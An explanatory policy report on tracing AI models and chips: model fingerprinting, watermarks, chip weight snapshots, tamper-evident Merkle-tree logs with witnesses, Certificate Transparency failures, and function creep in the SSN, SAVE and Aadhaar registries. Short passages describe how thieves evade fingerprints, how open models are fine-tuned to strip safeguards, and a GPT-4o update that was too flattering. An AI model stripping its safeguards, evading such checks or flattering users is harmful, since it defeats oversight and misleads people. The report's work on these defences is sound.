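To recognise a stolen model that someone has altered, investigators need a measurement that changes only slightly when the weights change. Researchers call this a fingerprint. It can miss a model derived from the original, or wrongly match one that someone else trained independently, which could lead to a false accusation of theft.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared its method, TrFP, with five earlier ones. The test paired 14 source models from seven families with 56 candidates, some of which were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of the sources. This gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones, or slightly fewer for PCS, an earlier method that cannot handle one kind of compression. A similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as a match.

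| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering does not affect | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same texts | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in the model's attention between conflicting prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
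| TrFP | How internal activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF's result was zero partly because of the cut-off. Its average score was 0.89 for related pairs and 0.73 for unrelated ones, so a higher cut-off would have rejected many of the false matches. But no cut-off would have separated the pairs completely. In a smaller test, REEF gave one Qwen model a higher score with an unrelated model than with a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model.

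Tang and colleagues found two reasons why unrelated models can get high similarity scores. First, the usual formula inflates scores when it compares thousands of internal values using only a few hundred texts. It gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1, which a corrected formula reduced to 0.001. Second, models that learn from similar data apparently come to represent it in similar ways. Unrelated models still averaged 0.69 after the correction, while versions of the same models with random, untrained weights averaged only 0.46.

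TrFP therefore measures how a model arrives at its internal representation of a text. A language model passes the text through a series of layers, each of which alters a long list of numbers. If h_l is the list entering layer l, the relative size of that layer's change is

ρ_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of the list treated as a vector. The fingerprint also records how ρ changes between neighbouring layers and how far the list has moved from its starting point. It combines these measurements for 200 texts and takes up less than 0.3 megabytes. Because it uses only lengths, a thief cannot defeat it by reordering the numbers inside the model, a cheap trick that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

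TrFP scores stayed close to 1 for six models that other developers made by further training Llama 2, including models for programming and mathematics. The scores also remained stable after pruning removed roughly 60 to 80 per cent of Llama 2's weights, whereas PCS then showed almost no similarity. Tang and colleagues report that the fingerprint also survives quantization, merging with other models and deliberate attempts to erase it.

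A national registry would need a larger test before relying on these results. Even with no false matches in 672 pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent, and the seven families provide less independent evidence than 672 separate models would. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, comparing one unknown file with 500 registered models would produce about two false matches. A match should therefore prompt an investigation, in which investigators could ask the developer for its earlier checkpoints.

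The 200 texts must also stay secret, because a thief who knew them could train the model to respond differently. So the developer can't calculate the fingerprint itself, as it could with a hash. Someone from the registry would have to run the texts through the model, perhaps on the developer's premises, without letting the developer's staff see them.

*SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint from the weights alone, so it doesn't need secret texts. It identified all six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 in its test, including some that two other methods, PCS and ICS, missed. Registries could use such a method first and keep the secret texts for disputed cases.

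Both methods require access to the suspect model's weights or internal activity. If a thief offers the model only as an online service, investigators have to work from its answers. The thief can disguise these answers without changing the weights, for example by instructing the model to reply only in English. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests a fingerprint for this situation against such instructions and against fine-tuning, pruning and merges in which the original model contributes as little as a tenth.

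### Watermarks and family trees

A developer can also plant a distinctive mark, called a watermark or sometimes a fingerprint, in a model before releasing it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates a change to the weights from a written description of the mark. The mark survived quantization, and most of the marked models kept it after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. A watermark can give clearer evidence than a natural similarity because the developer chose it in advance and could register a commitment to it. But it cannot help with models already in circulation without one.

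Watermarks are less dependable when someone modifies a model heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can each make current watermarks in a model's output undetectable. Researchers also lack standard tests for combinations of changes, such as merging two models and then using the result to train a third. That last step, distillation, is a particular problem because the new model learns from the old one's answers and need not inherit any of its weights.

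Researchers have reconstructed family trees by comparing many models using only their weights, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A registry could use such a tree to find which registered model an unknown one descends from, even if several people had modified it.

Casper and colleagues note that mapping a whole sharing site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. A registry would need fewer because it could compare each new model only with the registered ones. Merged models are harder to trace because they have more than one parent, and most methods are designed for a single line of descent. If a merged model caused harm, officials might be able to identify one of its ancestors but not how much that ancestor had contributed.

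### Snapshots taken by the chips

Fingerprints and watermarks are useful only once somebody has found a model to examine. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to discover large training runs that a developer has not declared. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The scheme works as follows:

1. At unpredictable times, software built into each chip records a hash of the weights in its memory.
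2. The developer keeps a full account of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the recorded hashes and ask the developer which run each one came from.
4. The developer produces the matching weights, and the inspectors check that the declared run could have led to them.

If the developer cannot match a hash to a declared run, the hash may come from a secret one. Any change to the weights changes the hash, which makes hashes poor at catching thieves but helps here. A similar model would not satisfy the inspectors, so the developer has to produce exactly the weights that were on the chip.

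Suppose a secret run uses 10,000 of a country's million chips, and each of the 10,000 records a hash during the run. If inspectors choose 300 of the million at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip from the run. But they can only choose from chips they know about, so a developer with 10,000 unlisted chips could use those and avoid inspection. Shavit's scheme therefore needs a directory of who owns the chips, which a chip registry would provide.

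*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates recording weights on chips as medium in feasibility and one to five years away. Large models are spread over many chips, so each chip would record only its own part. To check the developer's account, inspectors could repeat sections of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Whoever operates the data centre would then learn nearly everything about the run, including the architecture and training data.

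The hardest part is showing that no other training run could have produced the same weights. A model retains recently seen data better than older data, so inspectors can test whether it was trained on the declared data in the declared order. Liu and Sharma found that this kind of test does not reliably detect extra data that the developer did not declare. Repeating sections of the training is better suited to finding such data.

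Shavit also recognises that people can copy a trained model's weights without the scheme detecting it. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had trained a model within the rules but not know who was running it a year later.

### Models whose weights are public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could not recall those copies if it found a dangerous flaw. By contrast, when users found a 2025 update of GPT-4o too flattering, the company restored the previous version on its own servers.

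A registry cannot track who holds a public model, and the model can no longer be leaked. But the hash becomes more useful, because anyone can calculate it and compare it with the registered one. Public models often pass through several people, and anyone who modifies one could add a hidden harmful behaviour. A company that downloaded a model from an unfamiliar source could use the hash to check that it had the original developer's file.

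McKernon and colleagues want each entry to specify what the developer has published, since some release only the weights and others also release the code or training data. They expect regulators may eventually demand more safety testing of public models because a developer cannot correct a model after releasing it. Removing a public model from the registry would have a limited effect, because businesses and hosting companies might stop using it but people who already had a copy could keep running it at home.

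Modified versions are a harder problem. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of public text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a version that someone altered in an afternoon also took at least that much in total. On a literal reading of McKernon and colleagues' thresholds, whoever offered that version to the public would have to register it. Their proposal also requires developers of qualifying models to have a legally recognised organisation, so a student who wanted to fine-tune such a model and share it would first need to set one up.

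A more workable rule would count only the computing power used for the modification and treat smaller changes as part of the original entry. Dangerous variants would need separate treatment, because removing safeguards takes very little computing power. The people who publish such variants are unlikely to register them under either rule. Sharing sites would have to look for them, and could run a fingerprint test on each upload because they hold the weights. However, Casper and colleagues found that the documentation for the ten most-downloaded families of open models released in 2025 did not mention any method for tracing a model's origin.

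## How would anyone know that the registry had been altered?

Anyone who can edit an entry in an ordinary database can usually also erase the evidence of the edit. A well-tested remedy is the append-only log, which lets its keeper add entries but lets nobody change or remove one unnoticed. Web browsers have depended on such logs for years. A log exposes tampering only if people outside the registry keep checking it.

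### Who might alter the record

A smuggling ring could break into a chip registry's computers and delete the entries for chips it has sold to China, or bribe a clerk who already has access to do it. The authority that runs the registry might backdate an inspection it failed to carry out. Under a treaty, a government could order its national registry to lower the recorded number of chips at a site after foreign inspectors started asking about it.

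Passwords help keep out the smuggling ring, and a nightly backup would show what it had changed. Both also help against the clerk, as long as a second person has to approve each edit and someone else controls the backups. Neither helps against the authority or the government, which decide who gets a password and which backup counts as genuine.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for this harder case. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the keeper might cheat from the first day. Many earlier designs relied on the keeper being honest until an intruder took over, so they protected only the entries made before the break-in. The log is meant to make tampering detectable, as an inspector's seal does for a server. It is not meant to prevent tampering, since a keeper who has the disks can always alter or destroy what is on them.

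### A chain of hashes

A registry of this kind has to record events and never overwrite them. When a distributor sells 1,000 chips, the registry adds an entry for the sale and leaves the entry for the distributor's earlier purchase unchanged. Typing errors are also corrected by adding an entry. Officials find a chip's current owner by looking up its latest entry.

The simplest protection is a chain of hashes. The keeper hashes each new entry together with the previous result:

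c_j = H(c_(j−1) ‖ e_j)

Here e_j is entry number j, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses the same chain for records of AI systems in fields such as clinical trials. Kao proves that two different histories cannot end in the same value unless somebody finds two different inputs with the same hash.

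Suppose there are eight entries and the authority changes the third. Then c_3 and every later value up to c_8 change. The authority could recalculate all of them in an instant, so a chain that exists only on its own computers gives no protection. The authority has to sign and publish the latest value. Anyone who saved the signed c_8 in March can then show in May that the record has changed.

Checking a chain is slow because an auditor has to recalculate every value after an old entry to confirm it. Crosby and Wallach estimated that checking a randomly chosen entry among 80 million would require about 800 megabytes of data. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

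### The Merkle tree and its two proofs

To build a Merkle tree, the keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
             /                \
         N1-4                  N5-8
        /    \                /    \
    N1-2      N3-4        N5-6      N7-8
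    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
   L1  L2    L3  L4      L5  L6    L7  L8
```

L3 is the hash of entry 3, N3-4 is the hash of L3 and L4 together, and so on. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the second version of the technical standard for browser logs, give the exact rules:

L = H(00 ‖ entry)

N = H(01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 00 or 01 at the start stops anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as an entry. The keeper signs the root along with the number of entries and the time.

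Now suppose that entry 3 records a company's purchase of a chip, and the company wants to confirm that the entry is in the log. It has the text of the entry and the signed root. The registry sends it an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: L4, N1-2 and N5-8. The company hashes its entry to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N3-4, combines N1-2 with N3-4 to get N1-4, and combines N1-4 with N5-8. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the company has it.

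Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. With 20.2 million entries, one for each chip in Koopmanschap and Barten's total, the proof needs 25 hashes, because 20.2 million lies between 2^24 (about 16.8 million) and 2^25 (about 33.6 million). At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 800 bytes. If every chip had ten entries over its life, the proof would grow by only three hashes.

A consistency proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was the hash of N1-4 and N5-6. The registry sends an auditor N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8, and the auditor makes two calculations:

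1. Combining N1-4 with N5-6 must give yesterday's signed root.
2. Combining N5-6 with N7-8, then N1-4 with the result, must give today's signed root.

If the authority had altered entry 3 overnight, N1-4 would have changed, so the old value would fail the second test and the new value would fail the first. The same proof also reveals whether an entry has been deleted or a backdated one inserted. For 20.2 million entries, the proof contains at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, according to Laurie and colleagues' formula.

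These calculations would take little computing power. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core. At that rate, it would enter 20.2 million chips in just over three hours.

An inclusion proof is less useful for things that can be sold. A company could prove that the log contains its purchase of a chip without revealing a later entry that shows it sold the chip. One remedy is to add a dictionary commitment, a second structure that fixes one value for each label. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) uses this structure for the keys of messaging apps. In a chip registry, the label would be the chip and the value would be its current owner, so the registry could not prove two different current owners for the same chip under the same published commitment.

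Someone also has to check that each change was legitimate. *VCT* (2026) adapts these methods to records of conversations with AI models. Those records change as well as grow, so it has to test whether each update follows the rules. For chips, the main rule would be that the seller in each entry must be the owner in the chip's previous entry. An auditor with a copy of the log could test this for every chip.

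### When the keeper shows different logs to different people

A dishonest keeper can still run two logs and show them to different people. If a smuggler has bribed the registry, for example, the buyer might see a log that records the sale of 1,000 chips, while inspectors see one in which the seller still has them. Each log is consistent with its own past, so both kinds of proof succeed for the buyer and the inspectors. Laurie and colleagues accept that the checks in their standard cannot rule this out, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

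The deception fails as soon as the buyer and the inspectors compare their signed roots. If the roots cover the same number of entries but differ, the two signatures together prove that the keeper cheated. Getting people to compare roots is the difficult part. Researchers call the exchange of roots between users gossip. In *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues judged the few existing gossip methods unsuitable for near-term use.

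Kucherenko and colleagues would have users compare what the keeper shows them through their ordinary contacts, but their method assumes that everyone is always online. They also explain that the comparison cannot run entirely through the keeper, because when a user loses a device and starts again with a new key, the keeper could give everyone else a false key and cut the user off without anyone noticing. At least one contact therefore has to confirm the new key another way, such as in person.

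A registry with a few hundred large users could appoint independent witnesses instead. The procedure is short:

1. The registry sends each witness its new signed root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness approved.
2. The witness checks the proof and countersigns the new root. It never countersigns two different roots for the same number of entries.
3. Inspectors, owners and courts accept a root only if enough witnesses have countersigned it.

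Suppose there are N witnesses and a root needs k countersignatures. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the keeper needs two groups of k witnesses, and these groups must have at least

2k − N

members in common. Those members would have to break the rule and sign both. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, a single corrupt witness could be enough. If the requirement is four, the keeper needs three. But a stricter requirement also makes the registry easier to block, since two witnesses who refused to sign, or whose computers were down, could then stop it from publishing an accepted root. If all five must sign, one honest witness is enough to prevent the deception, and one obstructive witness is enough to halt the registry.

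A witness needs to store only the last root it approved and does not have to see any entries. A foreign agency could therefore act as a witness for a country's registry without learning who owns the chips. To keep outsiders from guessing short entries, the registry would add a random string to each one before hashing it, as with a commitment. The number of entries would still be visible.

Witnesses do not notice an entry that the keeper accepted but never put in the log. To guard against this, the registry should give each company a signed receipt for its filing. If the registry later cannot produce an inclusion proof, the receipt is evidence against it. But somebody has to request the proof, and a request for one chip tells the keeper which chip is under investigation. Inspectors with permission to read the whole log would do better to download it. At 500 bytes an entry, 20.2 million entries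 would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas began with a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities are companies that issue certificates vouching for websites' public keys, and browsers rely on these certificates when they connect to a site. The intruder issued a false certificate for Google's domains, which attackers used to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Website owners had no dependable way to find out that an authority had issued a certificate in their name.

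Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. In ACM Queue, Google rejected fixes that only add another set of trusted third parties or leave the decision to users. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to several logs and receive signed receipts. Major browsers refuse a certificate without enough receipts, usually two or three. Website owners, or companies they pay, watch the logs for certificates the owners did not request. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that the logs helped to expose unauthorised certificates from Symantec, then a large certificate authority.

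Treitz counts seven loggers that Chrome and Firefox trust and eight that Safari trusts. A logger usually runs several logs, each for certificates that expire in a particular period. These logs grow far faster than a chip registry would. One of Google's was growing by about 290,000 entries an hour in 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Google 'ParcelYard2026h2' log*.

The second version of the standard, RFC 9162, is not widely used, and Treitz knows of no software that uses it. Existing logs follow the first version, which has essentially the same trees and proofs. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate authority, is replacing its older logs with a newer type that is cheaper to run and more often available. The new type also removes the delay, typically up to 24 hours, between issuing a receipt and adding the certificate to the log.

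### How the logs have failed

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, a software engineer who has run an independent monitor of these logs for nine years, lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen of them were fatal to the log.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| Log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
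| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Signed root inconsistent with the rest of the log | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised secret key | 1 | 1 |

The checks can reveal a change to a single bit. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a failure in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it did not match the signed root. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, then flipped each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn until one version fitted the tree. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably changed a single bit before the operator signed the root.

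The operator could not repair the log, because it had already signed the faulty root and nobody can construct an entry to match a given hash. Browsers retired the log, but websites were unaffected because their certificates also had receipts from other logs. A national chip registry with only one log would have no backup, so it should keep at least two and agree in advance how witnesses would approve a replacement. It will also need that procedure when it changes its hash method, because an existing log cannot switch. Laurie and colleagues require the operator to freeze the old log and recommend starting a new one.

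Logs have continued to fail. Chrome retired the Yeti 2025 log in July 2025 after errors that *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) called unrecoverable. A Cloudflare engineer explained in the thread *Static CT Logs* (Vasily, 2026) that Chrome had rejected the company's new logs for the time being because they were intermittently unavailable.

An earlier fault in Cloudflare's logs is more instructive for a registry. In August 2025 Ayer noticed that some entries lacked part of the certificate chain that should have accompanied them. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) explained that Cloudflare could repair the entries by rewriting the data, because the tree did not cover that field. A dishonest keeper could have rewritten the field just as easily. If a chip registry hashed each chip's identifier and owner but not its location, its keeper could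 change every location without affecting any root.

Ayer attributes the failures mostly to innocent mistakes, and only one of the 23 stemmed from a security breach. All four of the inconsistent roots seem to have come from such mistakes. In one case, an operator used the same key for a test log. The list is good evidence that outside monitors notice accidents, even tiny ones, but weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because a keeper who showed two versions to two audiences without being caught would not be on it.

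Checking is also incomplete in everyday use, because none of the browsers that Treitz examined requests an inclusion proof itself. This is partly because the request would reveal to the log which website the user was visiting. With users' consent, Chrome instead sends a random sample of their receipts to an auditor run by Google, which checks that the certificates are in the logs. In Treitz's formal analysis, the basic system can identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate only if the log is honest. The auditor can remove the need for an honest log, but the proposed form of gossip cannot. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy also provides for continuous tests that each log is "append-only and consistent from every point of view".

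### Logs for software and AI models

Programmers use the same kind of log to protect software. The Go Checksum Database records hashes of published packages in the Go programming language, so a package's author cannot quietly give one user a different version from everyone else. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page notes that Sunlight, one of the main programs used to run the newer certificate logs, is partly based on the Go database. Sigstore, an open-source project, keeps a public log of software signatures.

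In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that signs the hashes of all the files in an AI model and can record the signature in Sigstore's log. A developer who recorded a signature there would leave public evidence of when it signed a particular set of weights. A registry of models could start from such records, but signing is voluntary, and a modified copy would have a different hash and so would not match the record.

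### A log with witnesses or a shared blockchain

A blockchain also links records with hashes, but a group of computers, called nodes, jointly decides what to add. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) regard this decentralisation as a blockchain's defining feature. They say blockchains are very hard to shut down or censor, and note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. They add that a blockchain does not keep its contents confidential by default.

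| | Log with witnesses | Shared blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | The registry | The nodes, under common rules |
| Who has the contents | The registry and anyone it allows | Normally every node |
| Protection against conflicting versions | Witnesses countersign one root | Nodes agree on one history |
| If the authority ignores a filing | The filing stays out, though a receipt can prove the omission | Other nodes can still add it |
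| If some participants drop out | Publication stops if too few witnesses remain | Usually continues if enough nodes remain |

For a national registry, the log is a better choice than a blockchain, because the law already makes one authority responsible for deciding which filings are valid, and companies will not want their holdings copied to dozens of computers. A blockchain is more useful where states cannot agree on who should keep the registry, or where a company has reason to fear that the authority will suppress its filing.

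A ledger with a single operator can also be combined with a public blockchain. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes Aquareum, a ledger of this kind that regularly copies its latest root to a blockchain. Everyone who looks there sees the same root, so the operator cannot maintain two versions for long. A registry could do this once a day and reveal only 32 bytes each time. Outsiders would still have to compare the root they had received with the one on the blockchain.

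### Witnesses between rival states

Intelligence agencies would be the expected attackers of a treaty on AI chips, and a government might be able to compel every company and university on its territory to sign whatever it told them to. An attack on the registry therefore couldn't be dismissed as something only an intelligence agency would attempt, which is how one participant on a cryptography mailing list dismissed an attack on Certificate Transparency. Ladd (2014), in *The Trouble with Certificate Transparency*, replied that no such agency had been needed at DigiNotar.

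The rivals themselves are therefore the natural witnesses. Under a treaty between the United States and China, an agency from each country would countersign every root of the other's registry. Crosby and Wallach's log needs only one incorruptible auditor, and the two sides don't have to agree on who that is. Each can rely on its own agency, provided that no root is accepted without that agency's signature.

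This arrangement would let either government paralyse the other's register by refusing to sign. The treaty could require a witness that refuses to sign to produce the failed proof within, say, three days. If it could not, signatures from a panel of other witnesses would be enough. The panel might include the treaty's technical body, standards agencies from countries outside the dispute and an international organisation such as the IAEA. Its members should use different software, because five witnesses running one program could all fail under the same attack. Ladd raised a similar concern, warning that logs run by certificate authorities would probably have the same bugs as the authorities' other systems.

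The two sides would also need to compare roots through a channel that neither keeper controlled. A root is only 64 characters long, so diplomats could exchange printed copies at a monthly meeting. A mismatch would mean that someone had altered the record or given the two sides different versions of it.

### What a log cannot show

An unaltered entry may still have been false from the start. In November 2015, two of Google's certificate logs accepted three certificates with invalid signatures because of a programming error, as Hurst (2016) reported in *INCIDENT RESPONSE*. The logs' trees protected those entries from alteration as well as any others. A chip registry's log would likewise preserve an operator's understated chip count.

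A corrupt official can also change a filing before it reaches the log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists this among the threats to public agencies' AI records, since an insider could alter a score after the model produces it but before anyone records it. A chip registry could reduce the risk by logging the company's own signed filing instead of a clerk's summary. The company could then compare the logged version with its own copy.

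Witnesses check only that new entries have been added to the log without changing earlier ones, so they do not catch false entries. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes an unusual case in which a witness can also check the entry itself. The log contains hardware measurements, and the witness is a second device that repeats the measurement and must get exactly the same result. The sale of a chip cannot be repeated, so an inspector still has to go and look at the hardware to test whether an ownership entry is true. If the entry proves false, the registry can add a correction but cannot remove the original, which is a problem if a law requires it to delete old data.

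Items that were never entered in the registry are even harder to find. Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because, as *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains, browsers reject certificates without a receipt. A certificate kept out of the logs therefore hardly works. DigiCert announced that from June 2026 it would log all its public website certificates, including those made only for tests, because Chrome's rules require it.

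McKernon and colleagues propose a duty to use only registered AI models, which would have a similar effect on honest businesses. But an unregistered AI chip calculates as fast as a registered one, so its owner loses nothing by leaving it out of the registry. That would change only if the hardware were built not to run without registration, which would turn the registry into a control. A government could keep a flawless log of a million chips, have its rival countersign every root, and still run another 50,000 chips that it had never entered.

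## What happened when national identity registries outgrew their purpose?

A tamper-evident log can reveal changes to its entries, but not whether officials have begun using an unchanged entry for a new purpose. No chip registry has existed long enough to show how likely that is, but registries of people have. The United States and India each issued people numbers for a fairly narrow purpose and now use those numbers for many others. Britain gave its register broad purposes from the start, then destroyed it within five years.

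### What counts as function creep

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications used the term every year but none had analysed it. Koops defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. A change is transformative if it alters what kind of system it is, and imperceptible if people don't recognise at the time that the change needs debate.

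Function creep happens when a system gradually takes on a new use without an open decision to allow it. For example, a librarian might give borrowing records to the police once after a phone call, and the practice might slowly become routine. If the town council had instead debated and voted to share the records, that would be an open change of policy, even if residents disliked it.

The distinction is less clear when a parliament openly approves ten small extensions without ever discussing their combined effect. Koops's definition can cover this case too, because a series of changes that looks like steady growth may turn the system into something else.

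Kornweitz, writing for the AI Now Institute, objects that definitions like this one treat function creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems normally take on new functions, so people should expect it. A rule that every new use of a registry needs a public debate might be enough if creep is an exception. But if it is normal, the registry's founders should assume that someone will reuse whatever they collect, and collect less.

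### From pension accounts to a general identifier

The United States created the Social Security number in 1936 only to record workers' earnings so that the government could calculate their benefits. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration's research office, describes how worried people already were about privacy. The Social Security Board promised that only government employees who needed the information for Social Security work would see it, and in June 1937 it made that promise its first regulation.

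State unemployment offices began using Social Security numbers to identify workers almost at once, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one, so within months the Board was issuing a number to anyone who asked. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. Most were slow to comply until computers arrived in the 1960s. The civil service adopted the number in 1961, the tax authority in 1962 and the Department of Defense in 1969. Congress required it from bank customers in 1970, applicants for federal benefits in 1975, food-stamp households in 1977 and blood donors in 1988.

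Officials had foreseen the problem. In 1971 a Social Security Administration task force proposed that the agency do nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier. Two years later a government report concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the number was unsuitable as one.

The expansion was mostly public. The official history lists new requirements in 17 years between 1970 and 1997, and in 16 of those years it attributes them to legislation. Congress approved the uses a few at a time and never voted to create a national identity number. Each law was an acknowledged change, but together the changes fit Koops's definition fairly well.

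The US government later withdrew some uses of the Social Security number. In 1999 Congress repealed a requirement to show it on driving licences, and in 2008 President George W. Bush made its use optional for federal agencies' new systems. By then the Social Security Administration had issued more than 450 million numbers, and nearly every legal resident had one. Banks, hospitals and universities had built their records around the number, and thieves used it to open accounts in other people's names.

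### Linking Social Security records to voter checks

In 2025 the government connected the Social Security records themselves to an immigration database, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE). Congress had created SAVE in 1986 to check whether noncitizens qualified for certain public benefits. According to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), for nearly four decades an agency generally looked up one person at a time, using a number from the immigration authorities. SAVE ordinarily could not confirm the citizenship of someone born in the United States, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no immigration file on that person.

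In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. The new version works as follows:

1. A state uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers, if it wishes for its entire voter roll.
2. DHS sends them to the Social Security Administration.
3. The Social Security Administration compares them with its own records and reports whether each person matches, is a citizen, was born abroad or has died.
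4. DHS gives the state a result for each voter. If it cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, it may tell the state to contact that person, who may then have to provide proof.

If a state checks a voter using only part of a Social Security number and there is a match, DHS receives the full number for its own records. The check can therefore add to the information DHS holds about American citizens.

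This change fits the definition of function creep better than most of the earlier ones. DHS launched the expanded system on 22 May 2025, and neither agency had published the required notice or invited public comment, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Blocks Trump Administration Expansion of SAVE Verification Database*.

The Social Security Administration had never needed an up-to-date record of who was a citizen. It does not require people to report when they become citizens, because the change would not necessarily affect their benefits. It warned that its citizenship data was accurate for its own programmes but "may not be current" when used later for other purposes. The appeals court describes two people who received their Social Security numbers before becoming citizens and who say the records still list them as noncitizens. One had tried to correct the record and failed.

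By September 2026 SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300, according to government figures reported in WVIA's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Texas ran all 18 million of its voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724. County officials gave those voters 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anyone who did not respond. About 20 per cent later turned out to be citizens and got their registrations back, and the state referred 117 cases for investigation. The true share of citizens among those flagged is probably higher, because some citizens may never have responded.

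In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the linked system at an early stage, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. On 22 June 2026, after full argument, she set the system aside. Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, wrote that Congress had acted decades ago to prevent "precisely this type of centralized data bank". She found that DHS had no authority to build it and that it violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. On 4 September the appeals court refused to suspend her order, partly because the government had not raised its main arguments in time.

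Three weeks later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the order until the appeal is over. This let the system run again, though the Court has not finally decided whether it is legal. The majority thought the government would probably win because of a 1996 immigration law on answering states' questions about citizenship. Three justices dissented. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that no government had used the law this way in the thirty years since it passed.

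In March 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to use SAVE and other federal records for a further purpose, compiling a list of adult citizens in every state. States that challenged the order lost at the Supreme Court in August, at least for now (WGVU News, 2026). The administration has also built a separate "data lake" for immigration officials that holds biometric, tax, employment and medical records, among others, according to Reichmann in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*.

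### Aadhaar, from welfare to mobile phones

India began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010, mainly so that welfare benefits would reach the right people. Each resident who enrols gives ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a photograph, and receives a 12-digit number. The system compares every new enrolment with the existing ones, which makes it hard for one person to get two numbers and claim benefits twice. Parliament did not pass a law to govern the programme until March 2016, when nearly a billion people already had a number.

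The largest extensions came the following year. Parliament amended the income tax law to require Aadhaar to file a return and to keep a tax number. The telecoms department told phone companies to use it to re-verify existing customers. A new rule under the anti-money-laundering law required people to link their Aadhaar numbers to their bank accounts. Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018) also lists school admissions, property registrations, vehicle purchases, and birth and death certificates among the services that came to require it. Section 57 of the 2016 Act also allowed private companies to use the number under any law or contract.

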